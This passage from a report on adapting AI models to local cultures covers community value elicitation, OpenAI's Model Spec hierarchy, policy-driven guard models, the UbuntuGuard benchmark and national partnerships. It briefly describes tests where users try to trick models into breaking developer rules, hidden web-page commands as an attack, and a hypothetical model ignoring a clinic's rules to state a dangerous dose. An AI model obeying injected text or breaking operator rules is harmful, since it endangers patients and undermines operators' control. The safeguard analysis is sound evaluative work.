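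Evaluators in India and Japan picked the retrained model's answer as more typical of their country a little over 70 percent of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58 percent, which could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues had selected the questions on which the two models differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversation. The method moves a model towards a country's average, but the trained models remained far more alike than the countries are, with only about 18 percent of the variation found between countries.

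### Agreeing on written principles

People can vote on the rules a model should follow instead of comparing its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with 1,002 American adults. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a model. In this method, a model takes the place of human raters, choosing the answer in each pair that better fits the principles.

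To prevent a large group from outvoting a small one, the researchers sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 70 percent of participants belong to one group and 30 percent to another. If 99 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 75 percent support overall but scores only 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.20. If 90 percent of the large group and 85 percent of the small one agree, the statement scores about 0.77. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

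The resulting model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it did equally well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between those principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects only groups that the sorting detects, and the sorting found just two among the participants. Members of a small religious community whose votes were split between these two groups would have had no veto.

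### Who speaks for a community

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to serve people whose values conflict. *Fluent but Foreign* sets out three versions of it. A model can present the range of reasonable views in every answer, adapt to the views each user asks for, or give each view as often as people in the population hold it. The third version suits a simulated opinion poll but would be odd in a clinic, where the advice a woman received on contraception would depend on chance. Presenting several views treats her more fairly, but a patient who needs to decide quickly may find it unhelpful.

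A developer can also train the model to please the worst-served group as much as possible, instead of the average person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) names two such methods, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization. Suppose a majority makes up 70 percent of the population. One model satisfies 90 percent of the majority and 20 percent of the minority, while another satisfies 65 and 60 percent. The first satisfies more people overall, 69 percent against 63.5, but a developer who puts the worst-served group first would choose the second. This approach protects a minority only if somebody has identified it as a group, and it can give a small group with extreme demands a lot of influence.

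How a project recruits people can determine which generation's views prevail before anyone votes. The evaluators in *PLURAL* came from an online work platform and were disproportionately young and male. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. In rural Malawi, that rule would exclude many older people and many of the women the clinic treats. A village meeting might have the opposite bias, because young people may not contradict their elders in public. A project could interview age groups separately, and men and women separately, and publish the disagreements before combining the answers.

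Governments have a similar advantage over their citizens. A ministry that pays for a model can choose who judges its answers, and it may prefer people who approve of the ministry. Representative surveys are a partial check because they include opinions that officials dislike. They work less well where people are afraid to answer honestly. In the Indian data on military rule, 19 percent of respondents gave no opinion, and a model trained on the remaining answers would leave those people out.

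### Local choice and universal rights

The strongest argument for letting communities decide is that the model will reflect somebody's values anyway. If local people do not choose them, a foreign company's employees and paid raters will, and they will not have to live with the results. Local people also know things that outsiders miss, such as how a woman can bring up contraception at home without starting a quarrel. Te Hiku Media makes a similar case for keeping control of its Māori recordings.

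But a community's values can harm its own members. *PLURAL* reproduces survey answers as they stand, so if a respondent believes that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that belief. Hearing those arguments in her own language does not help a woman looking for work. People with power are also more likely than those they mistreat to be asked what the local culture is. For these reasons, many people want universal rights to set minimum protections that no local majority can remove.

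Models already have a floor of some kind. Training on *PLURAL* hardly changed how the models answered questions about gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the original developer's safety training limited the change. Huang and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration has a better claim to authority than a company's private rules, though an imperfect one, because Malawi was still under British rule when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. Malawi's 1994 constitution also prohibits sex discrimination, so a developer there could base much of the floor on national law.

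With such a floor, a community could still decide most of what makes advice feel local, including how to address an elder, when to involve the family and how directly to discuss sex. The model could also describe a common belief accurately without recommending it. If an unmarried 19-year-old asked the clinic's assistant about contraception, it could acknowledge that her parents might object and suggest a private conversation with a nurse, but it would still have to tell her what the clinic offers. The floor helps less when people who accept the same rights disagree about what those rights require. Countries that endorse the Universal Declaration have opposite laws on abortion, and the clinic would have to follow Malawi's, whatever its patients or the model's developer believed.

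## Steering a model with written policies

A clinic that has settled such questions can write its decisions down as rules and give them to a model without changing any weights. If the health ministry revises its guidelines, a nurse can edit the rules the same day, whereas updating the model by training would require new examples and another run. The clinic can put the rules in the system prompt, where they shape the answer as the model writes it, or give them to a guard model, which checks answers that another model has already written. If the clinic does both, the guard can catch some answers where the first model didn't follow the rules.

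### The order of authority

A hosted model gets instructions from several parties. The company that built it has trained it to follow certain rules, the clinic writes a system prompt, and the patient makes requests. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, sets out which instructions take precedence. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). The table below uses "operator" for what OpenAI calls a developer, a business or clinic that builds a service on another company's model.

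| Level | Who writes the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages to the model | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI, and the operator for the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | The operator, and the user for the defaults |
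| Guideline | OpenAI | The operator or the user, even by implication |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults, which apply unless an operator or user explicitly overrides them. Tone and style are guidelines, which the model can drop when the context calls for it.

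A clinic's system prompt has developer authority, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. The clinic can tell the model to answer in Hausa, keep to maternal health and never state a dose. If a patient asks for a dose, the clinic's rule outranks her request. But the clinic cannot authorise anything a root or system rule forbids.

Text that the software retrieves from documents has no authority under the Model Spec, so that a stranger cannot control the model by hiding commands in a web page. A clinic that adds treatment guidelines through retrieval should therefore tell the model in the system prompt to follow them.

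OpenAI lets operators be restrictive partly because it expects those with overly strict rules to lose users to competitors. Competition is weak protection for people the market does not serve. If a ministry runs the only health assistant in a woman's language and forbids it to discuss contraception, she has no competing service to turn to.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again on October 29. The October revision reorganised the text around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that operators and users can change. A changed default can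 alter answers that an operator's prompt does not cover, so operators should still retest their prompts after each revision.

The models also do not always follow the order. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the text and can never cover every situation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of one kind of failure in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Testers told each model in a developer message not to produce a certain phrase, then tried to trick it into producing the phrase with user messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 and the 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.66. Few patients would try to trick a clinic's assistant, and newer models may do better, but a small model on a clinic's own computer could well break a rule that a larger one would follow.

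Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution, lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, operators and end users. Much of the document consists of broad principles instead of ranked rules. It also contains some hard constraints, and generally puts Anthropic's interests before those of operators and users, as the legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Operators can restrict or adjust Claude's default behaviour, but they cannot turn it against users. For example, if a patient's life is in danger, Claude should point her to emergency help whatever the operator's instructions.

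Operators also have to accept the company's terms of use, which apply to them, not to the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health, and these have been in force since November 12. A clinic would need to check these terms before writing its first rule.

### Cultural prompting

Instead of writing a list of rules, many operators simply tell the model whose culture to adopt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) calls this cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models. Without special instructions, all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought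 the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories.

Later tests in *Fluent but Foreign* and *PLURAL* found little benefit from naming a country in the prompt. This is compatible with the earlier result from Tao and colleagues, who counted the countries for which the fit improved, so a tiny improvement counted as much as a large one. Some of the shift in a model's answers may also come from the prompt's wording rather than the country it names, since a change of tone alone can shift them.

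Naming a culture also leaves the model to infer what that culture implies. A clinic that tells a model its patients are Hausa may get advice that reflects what outsiders have written about Hausa people, similar to Sarvam-M's tourist-brochure version of India. A rule such as "offer her a private conversation with a nurse" leaves less to infer, and the clinic can check whether the model followed it.

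### A guard model that applies any policy

Most guard models learn their rules from examples. A developer labels thousands of texts as safe or unsafe and trains the guard to tell them apart. The guard never receives the rules themselves, so a clinic that wanted to change a rule would have to label new examples and retrain the guard.

In October 2025, OpenAI released an alternative called gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard available with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters. The operator gives it a written policy and a text to check, which can be a user's message, a model's answer or a whole conversation. ROOST, a non-profit that helped test the guard, calls this design "bring your own policy" in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. The guard reasons about how the policy applies, then returns that reasoning with a verdict. It does not block anything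 itself, and operators decide "how, if at all" to use the verdict, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A clinic might hold back any answer that fails the check and send the patient's question to a nurse.

OpenAI tested the guards by giving them several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger guard got 46.3 percent of texts right and the smaller one 43.6 percent. The general-purpose gpt-oss models that OpenAI built them from scored about 32 percent, so the extra training helped. OpenAI's own internal guard reached 52.2 percent. Accuracy on a single policy is higher than these figures, because one wrong verdict makes the whole text count as wrong. A guard with an 80 percent chance of being right on each of three policies would get all three right only about half the time, if its errors were independent.

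OpenAI names two drawbacks. A guard trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, though few clinics could collect that many. The reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing. OpenAI reduces this by having small, fast classifiers pick out the texts that need a closer look. A clinic with a few hundred questions a day could probably check every answer, but it would need a computer that can run a second model, which rules out most phones.

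The guard's reasoning helps a nurse understand why it stopped an answer, but she should check that reasoning against the written policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that do not match the policy.

OpenAI did not publish a test of the guards on policies in other languages, but it did test them on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the smaller guard averaged 77 percent but scored 64 in Swahili and 53 in Yoruba. The larger one averaged 81 percent, with 73 in Swahili and 60 in Yoruba. The test did not include Hausa or Chichewa.

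### UbuntuGuard and African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well guards apply policies in African languages. The researchers started from questions written for Google's Amplify Initiative to draw bad answers out of models. For that project, 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages. The researchers used some of the English questions.

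GPT-5 received each question with its country, subject and other context, and drafted five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. One Nigerian question was whether to become a pastor, given that pastors are said to be rich. Under GPT-5's rules for this question, an assistant should never present the work as a path to quick wealth or make assumptions about whether women can be ordained.

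For each question, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 then wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one of them. In the failing conversation about pastors, the assistant first tells the user to think about her calling and spiritual growth, but later suggests that she start her own ministry, which could be "a lucrative venture". The reply isn't hateful or obscene, so a guard could detect the violation only by applying the policy itself.

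The researchers used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into 11 African languages, then used an automatic tool based on a GPT model to score 3,572 of the translated pairs for quality. One native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo reviewed 20 pairs to find the score at which translations kept their meaning. The researchers set the cut-off at 70 out of 100 and discarded any pair if either its policy or its conversation scored lower. They dropped Tumbuka because its conversations averaged 0.38 and its policies 0. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages, including 278 in Hausa but only 39 in Nyanja (also called Chichewa).

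The researchers report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that break the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking conversations that the guard flags).

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose 50 of 100 conversations break the policy, and a guard flags 40, of which 30 are real violations. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. A guard that flagged all 100 conversations would also score 67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. UbuntuGuard pairs each failing conversation with a compliant one, so about half its items should be violations, and a score near 67 is poor.

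Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models in three conditions. The English condition used English for both the policy and the conversation. The cross-lingual condition paired an English policy with a conversation in an African language, and the fully local condition used the African language for both.

| Model | Type | English | Cross-lingual | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
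| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Guard with fixed rules | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| CultureGuard (8 billion) | Multilingual guard with fixed rules | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | Guard with written policy | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | Guard with written policy | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | Guard with written policy | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
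| gpt-oss (120 billion) | General model | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | General model | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671 billion) | General model | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

Good guard and general models make few mistakes in English, but in African languages even the best miss many violations or flag many harmless answers. Fixed-rule guards are at a disadvantage in this test because their training covers general categories of harm, not topics such as how to advise a would-be pastor in Nigeria.

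Abdullahi and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that large general models consistently beat specialised guards. Only DeepSeek beat the guard gpt-oss-safeguard in the fully local condition, with about thirty times as many parameters, and only Llama 3.3 beat it in the cross-lingual condition. For a group with one modest computer, gpt-oss-safeguard looks like the best choice of the models tested.

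The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did surprisingly badly in the fully local condition, scoring 51.96, well below what a guard would get by flagging everything. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that its safety training fitted it too closely to English patterns, but they did not test this. When the policies were in English, the same guard slightly outperformed the general model it was built from. Whatever the cause, a clinic should not assume that the bigger version is safer.

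Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English, but translation quality may partly explain this. In every language, the policies had lower average translation scores than the conversations. In Hausa, the averages were 66 for policies and 93 for conversations before the researchers removed the worst pairs. Policies that a Hausa speaker wrote with care might do better than the translated ones in this test.

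The automatic scores are also uncertain for languages that no native speaker checked. Ewe had the highest average score for translated policies, yet models misjudged 41 percent of its conversations in the cross-lingual condition, the highest error rate of any language. The researchers attribute this to the base models' poor grasp of Ewe. But the scoring tool is also a language model, and it may have missed bad translations because its own grasp of Ewe is poor. In the fully local condition, error rates ranged from 24 percent for Swahili to 44 percent for Nyanja, although 39 items are too few for a precise figure.

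UbuntuGuard measures whether a guard can apply a detailed policy about an African setting. It doesn't test African communities' own rules. The experts wrote the questions, but GPT-5 wrote the policies, which may not match the experts' views of what suits Nigeria or Malawi. The people affected by a policy would have to judge whether it is a good one.

None of the tested models had trained on policies and conversations in African languages. UbuntuGuard includes about 15,000 such training items, 1,171 of them in Nyanja, so a university group could try to improve an open guard model by training it on them. The group would first have to clean the data, because the researchers saved money by scoring the translations of only the test items.

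### A clinic's policy in English and Hausa

Suppose that a maternity clinic in northern Nigeria writes three rules for an assistant that answers patients in Hausa. A staff member might translate them like this:

| English | Hausa |
|---|---|
| 1. If a pregnant woman reports bleeding, a severe headache or blurred vision, tell her to go to hospital at once. | Idan mai ciki ta ce tana zubar da jini, ko tana da matsanancin ciwon kai, ko ba ta gani sosai, a gaya mata ta tafi asibiti nan take. |
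| 2. Never state how much medicine to take. Tell her to ask a nurse. | Kada a faɗi yawan maganin da za a sha. A gaya mata ta tambayi ma'aikaciyar jinya. |
| 3. If she asks whether vaccines cause infertility, say that they do not, and do not mock her. | Idan ta tambaya ko allurar rigakafi tana hana haihuwa, a ce ba ta hanawa, kuma kada a yi mata ba'a. |

The clinic puts the rules in the system prompt and also gives them to the guard. A woman who is eight months pregnant writes in Hausa that her head has hurt badly since yesterday, and asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take. The model does not follow its instructions and drafts a reply telling her to take two and rest. A severe headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure, so she could die if she follows this advice.

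The guard receives the rules, her message and the draft. If it works as intended, it reasons that the draft breaks rule 1, because she reported a listed symptom and the draft does not send her to hospital, and rule 2, because the draft states a dose. It returns a verdict of "violation". The clinic's software then holds back the draft, sends her a message written in advance by a nurse telling her to go to hospital at once, and alerts the nurse on duty.

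Small details of the Hausa wording can change a rule's meaning. *Kada* makes the second rule a prohibition, and if a translator left it out, the rule would become an instruction to state the dose. English "nurse" can mean a man or a woman, but *ma'aikaciyar jinya* means a female nurse, and the clinic may have only a man on duty. *Hana haihuwa*, literally "prevent childbirth", is also a common term for contraception, so a rule on family planning could use the same words as the rumour about vaccines. A midwife who speaks Hausa would probably notice these problems, which translation software might miss.

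UbuntuGuard suggests that the clinic should start by giving the guard the English rules, even though the conversations are in Hausa. The clinic still needs a Hausa version so that patients and staff who don't read English can object to a rule. It could then have nurses label 200 Hausa answers as acceptable or not, run the guard on those answers with each version of the rules, and keep the version that leads to fewer serious mistakes.

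The clinic should also expect many false alarms, because violations will be much rarer in practice than in the benchmark. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers a week and 20 of them break the rules. A guard that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 20 percent of good answers would have an F1 of 80 on a balanced test, about the best fully local score in UbuntuGuard. At the clinic, it would flag 16 of the 20 bad answers, along with 196 good ones. Nurses would have to review all 212 each week, and might soon stop reading them carefully. The clinic could reduce this work by using the guard only for the rules on danger signs and doses, where a missed violation does the most harm.

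### The limits of written policies

A written policy cannot teach a model a language. A model with poor Hausa will still write poor Hausa when told to write it well, and it may misunderstand the symptom that should trigger a rule. If the guard misreads the same local word for bleeding, the answer will pass the check. The clinic could machine-translate each conversation into English before the guard checks it, since guards do much better in English, but a translation error could then hide a violation or introduce a false one. If the available models barely know a language, somebody has to retrain a model or build a good translator before a policy is of much use.

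A policy also works only while the operator applies it. With a hosted model, the company's root rules and filters stay in place even if the clinic deletes its entire prompt. If the clinic runs the system itself, whoever manages the computer can remove the system prompt or switch off the guard, perhaps only because the checks slow down replies. No outside company would notice, and the assistant would look the same on patients' phones.

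## Adapting a model together with its developer

A clinic can write rules for a hosted model, but it cannot make the model better at Hausa. The developer can do this because it holds the weights and can add new text, examples and tests to its training. In a partnership, the local side contributes what the developer lacks, such as recordings, school curricula, fluent experts and testers. It often brings public money too. The developer supplies the model, the engineers who train it and the servers that run it.

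A ministry can set conditions by contract or by law. Two Greek ministries did so for secondary schools in May 2026, according to 박's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. Schools that use AI must put a trained teacher in charge and assess privacy risks first. They may not leave grading decisions entirely to software or use it to profile pupils. But these rules bind the schools, and the developer still decides how much to change the model.

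### What OpenAI lets governments change

OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (2025) offered governments help building data centres, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a joint fund for local startups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that it was not yet clear how much OpenAI would customise ChatGPT.

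In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on February 6, 2026, OpenAI explained that a local version can speak the local language with a local accent, use a different tone, follow local law and reflect cultural norms. The version for Estonian students can also draw on the national curriculum and local teaching methods. The limits on these changes depend on who provides the service.

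| Limit | Where OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Every use of its models |
| No targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, and no eroding of participation in civic life | Every use of its models |
| Protection of users' privacy | Every use of its models |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Consumer products that OpenAI provides itself, such as ChatGPT |
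| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Consumer products that OpenAI provides itself |
| A notice in each answer where the law has made OpenAI leave something out, and where it has added something | Consumer products that OpenAI provides itself |

OpenAI's "red lines" are limits that apply everywhere, but its promise on the balance of facts is narrower. The Model Spec makes objectivity a default that an operator can override, so a company or ministry that builds its own service on an OpenAI model may have more freedom to slant the answers than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT.

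The notice has to say what type of information was removed and why, but not give the information itself. Suppose a country banned giving unmarried people advice on contraception. ChatGPT would have to tell an unmarried 19-year-old there that it had left out advice on contraception because of the law, so she would at least know to ask elsewhere. But OpenAI has also promised easy access to safety-critical information, and it would have to decide whether advice on contraception counts.

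### The Estonian school pilot

Estonia started its AI Leap programme in 2025, when 64 to 90 percent of its students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The programme gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that guides them towards an answer instead of giving it to them. If a student asks for an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

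Estonians decided much of this behaviour. Educational psychologists in the country wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as asking students to explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The programme tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. According to the e-Governance Academy, the designers put learning skills ahead of knowledge because Estonian pupils already have the best PISA test results in Europe. The programme also insisted that nobody train the underlying model on students' conversations, and that the app direct students in distress to Estonian support services.

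Students got access only in late January 2026, because parliament first had to create a legal basis for using AI in lessons. By May they were using and liking the app less than hoped. The results below come from a presentation by TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs AI Leap.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Invited students who had opened an account | 63% (12,417 of 19,674) | 80% |
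| Account holders who used the app in a month | 46% (5,705) | 60% |
| Students' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.07 | 4.2 |
| Recommendation score, from −100 to 100 | −27.5 | Above 0 |

In the same month, OpenAI's *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026) said that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students. About that many students were invited, but only 29 percent of them used the app in a month.

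The recommendation score is the share of users who would warmly recommend the app minus the share who would not recommend it. About 20 percent were enthusiastic, so the score implies that nearly half were critical. Only 182 students answered the survey, and they may not be typical. Their main complaints were that the app asked too many questions, that it answered only in Estonian by default, which confused students studying foreign languages, and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. An earlier trial with about 900 students had gone better, and Apolitical reports that those students liked being asked questions.

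The first complaint is about behaviour the psychologists asked for. A student may dislike a tutor that withholds the answer and still learn more from it, so low satisfaction does not show that the design is wrong. But the app can't help students who close it and open the free version of ChatGPT. TI-Hüpe plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in the second year.

Schools also differed widely in how well they coped, according to *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht that draws on 33 interviews in five schools. In some, people did not even know how to create an account.

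No results on learning are available yet. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of more than 9,000 students with Stanford University and OpenAI. TI-Hüpe expects to publish interim results during the 2026/27 school year and final results a year later. OpenAI has become more careful about what counts as evidence. In May it presented figures from other countries, such as a million Jordanian students using an AI assistant, as signs of positive impact. By November, according to 박, it was warning that accounts, use and satisfaction do not prove that anyone has learned more, and recommending independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. OpenAI's own part in the Estonian trial falls short of that standard, although a university leads the work.

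The local content is also less complete than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI wrote in February that the pilot incorporated local curricula, but TI-Hüpe lists the Estonian curriculum among the developments planned for the second year. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, which summarises a study by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, warns that the app may not be grounded well enough in the curriculum, Estonian learning materials and local culture. It also describes a risk of "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with the Estonian state's.

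### A version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its limits, the news site Semafor published *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), about a version for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

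OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of its chatbot for the UAE government's own use. Unnamed people said this version would accommodate the country's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is evidence of what the UAE wanted but doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it, and the two sides were still working out the details. OpenAI would also keep offering its global version in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer.

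The partnership grew on November 2, 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on government services, investment and energy. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government is already testing OpenAI's models on permits for food imports. The system checks applications against the regulations and shows the rule behind each assessment, and officials make the final decision. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

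A senior official dates the start of the government's partnership with OpenAI to early 2026, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), which fits the timing of Semafor's report. The new deals confirm that OpenAI is working closely with the government, but a model doesn't need to follow a political line to check a food permit. The claim about the monarchy's political line still comes from only one unnamed person.

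Whether OpenAI's published limits would permit such a version depends on who uses it and who provides it. Suppose an Emirati asks whether the UAE should elect its leaders. If ChatGPT gave only the case for the monarchy, OpenAI would break its promise on the balance of facts. If the law required ChatGPT to leave out the case for elections, it would have to tell the user about the omission.

That promise does not clearly cover a version that only officials use, since OpenAI would not offer it directly to consumers. Officials also have legitimate reasons to want a model that sticks to government policy, for instance when drafting a speech. The red lines would still forbid them to use it to track down and persecute critics.

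A public service that Inception42 built on an OpenAI model, perhaps for schools, would be the hardest case. It would not be OpenAI's own consumer product either, and its operator could override the default of objectivity. Teaching a whole generation a single political line might count as large-scale manipulation, which the red lines forbid everywhere, but OpenAI's statement sets no threshold. OpenAI would have to make that judgment about a partner in a region where it is raising money. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the company was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round when it signed the November deals.

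Outsiders can check ChatGPT for a slant by asking it the same questions in Abu Dhabi and in London, but they can't test a version that only officials can open. Albergotti doubts that governments will be able to control AI as well as they have controlled social media, because people can turn to open models small enough to run on a phone. Many models handle Arabic well, so this is a real alternative for Arabic speakers, but much less so for Chichewa speakers.

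### Partnerships with experts and language communities

A community without a government contract can still supply expertise. For Google's Amplify Initiative, 155 African experts wrote test questions. Health workers know which rumours reach their patients and which local remedies are dangerous, and an engineer in California would probably not think to test for either. But when a question exposes a bad answer, Google still has to decide whether to spend money on fixing it. A ministry might use its contract to insist on the fix, but the experts have no contract.

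Most of what the large companies offer language communities helps those communities build something of their own. Examples are the grants and cloud credits for LINGUA Africa, Microsoft's code for BYOL, and the open weights from Meta that Jacaranda Health retrained. None of this commits the companies to improving their own products in those languages. A Chichewa speaker who uses Copilot or Gemini benefits only if the company later uses the local work to train its own models.

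Estonia had more choice of developers. Its education ministry opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. The programme now uses Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. A buyer that can go to a competitor can more easily insist on conditions such as the ban on training with students' conversations.

### Why developers sign and who gets no offer

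Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so subscriptions there will never matter much to OpenAI. A government contract gives OpenAI more reason to adapt a model, because one customer pays for thousands of users and may cover the fixed cost of the adaptation. Axios points out that OpenAI also needs customers around the world to earn back what it spends on data centres.

The company gains evidence and reputation too. In e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*, the Estonian side calls the country "a sort of testbed" for new learning applications. OpenAI may not train on the students' conversations, but if the trial shows that the app improves learning, it can show that result to other education ministries. Investment can be another motive. MGX, a technology fund that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

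Diplomacy also affects which countries OpenAI works with. The company presents its programme for countries as an alternative to authoritarian AI, and an executive told Axios that the world would have to choose between the two. OpenAI works with the US government to decide where it can offer its technology. A small country may therefore get attention because the US government doesn't want it to choose a Chinese model, while a country on bad terms with the US may get none.

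By May 2026, OpenAI's education programme had partners in Estonia, Greece, Italy, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the UAE, Jordan and Singapore, but none in sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI was selecting more countries for later in the year, but a partner needs money, officials who can manage the project and usually a university that can test the results. AI Leap had a budget of €4 million for its pilot year, half from the state and half from private partners. That is about €160 for each student and teacher it invited, including training and research. Few low-income countries could pay that much per person. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) warns that AI will deepen the divide between school systems that can afford it and those that cannot.

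A deal with a government can also fail to serve some of the country's residents. More than a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their mother tongue, but the school app answers in Estonian outside language lessons. That fits the state's policy on schooling, but it gives Russian-speaking students another reason to prefer ordinary ChatGPT. Groups in open conflict with their government are worse off, because a developer that negotiates with the ministry may never hear from them.

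### Bargaining with data and public contracts

Schlaepfer proposes that language communities bargain with developers for better and safer performance in their languages. Archives, public broadcasters and cultural institutions could require a company to commit to this before it uses their collections, and governments could write similar conditions into their contracts to buy AI services.

A vague promise to support Chichewa would be hard to enforce, so the agreement would need a test. Malawi's public broadcaster might release its recordings in five batches. The company would receive each new batch only after its model had reached an agreed score on 500 questions written by midwives and kept private so that nobody could train on them. A second condition could limit how often the model complies with harmful requests in Chichewa. Estonia's national language institute has already begun to test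 models on Estonian, local culture and safety, which is part of what such an agreement would need.

The plan's weakness is that a developer loses very little by refusing. A few thousand hours of Chichewa would hardly change a model's overall quality, but without them Chichewa speakers would keep getting poor answers. Text already on the open web gives its owners no leverage, as GhanaNLP discovered with its Twi collections. Schlaepfer therefore hopes for coalitions. Malawi could negotiate jointly with Zambia and Mozambique, where people also speak Chichewa, or a larger group of African states could offer many languages together.

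Public contracts look more promising, because the company wants the sale. A government planning to buy an English-language assistant for its civil servants could require the supplier to work on Chichewa too. The supplier might raise its price to cover the work, and a small contract would buy only a small improvement. Still, the government would be using money it had already planned to spend. Aid donors that pay for software in several countries could add the same requirement to their grants.

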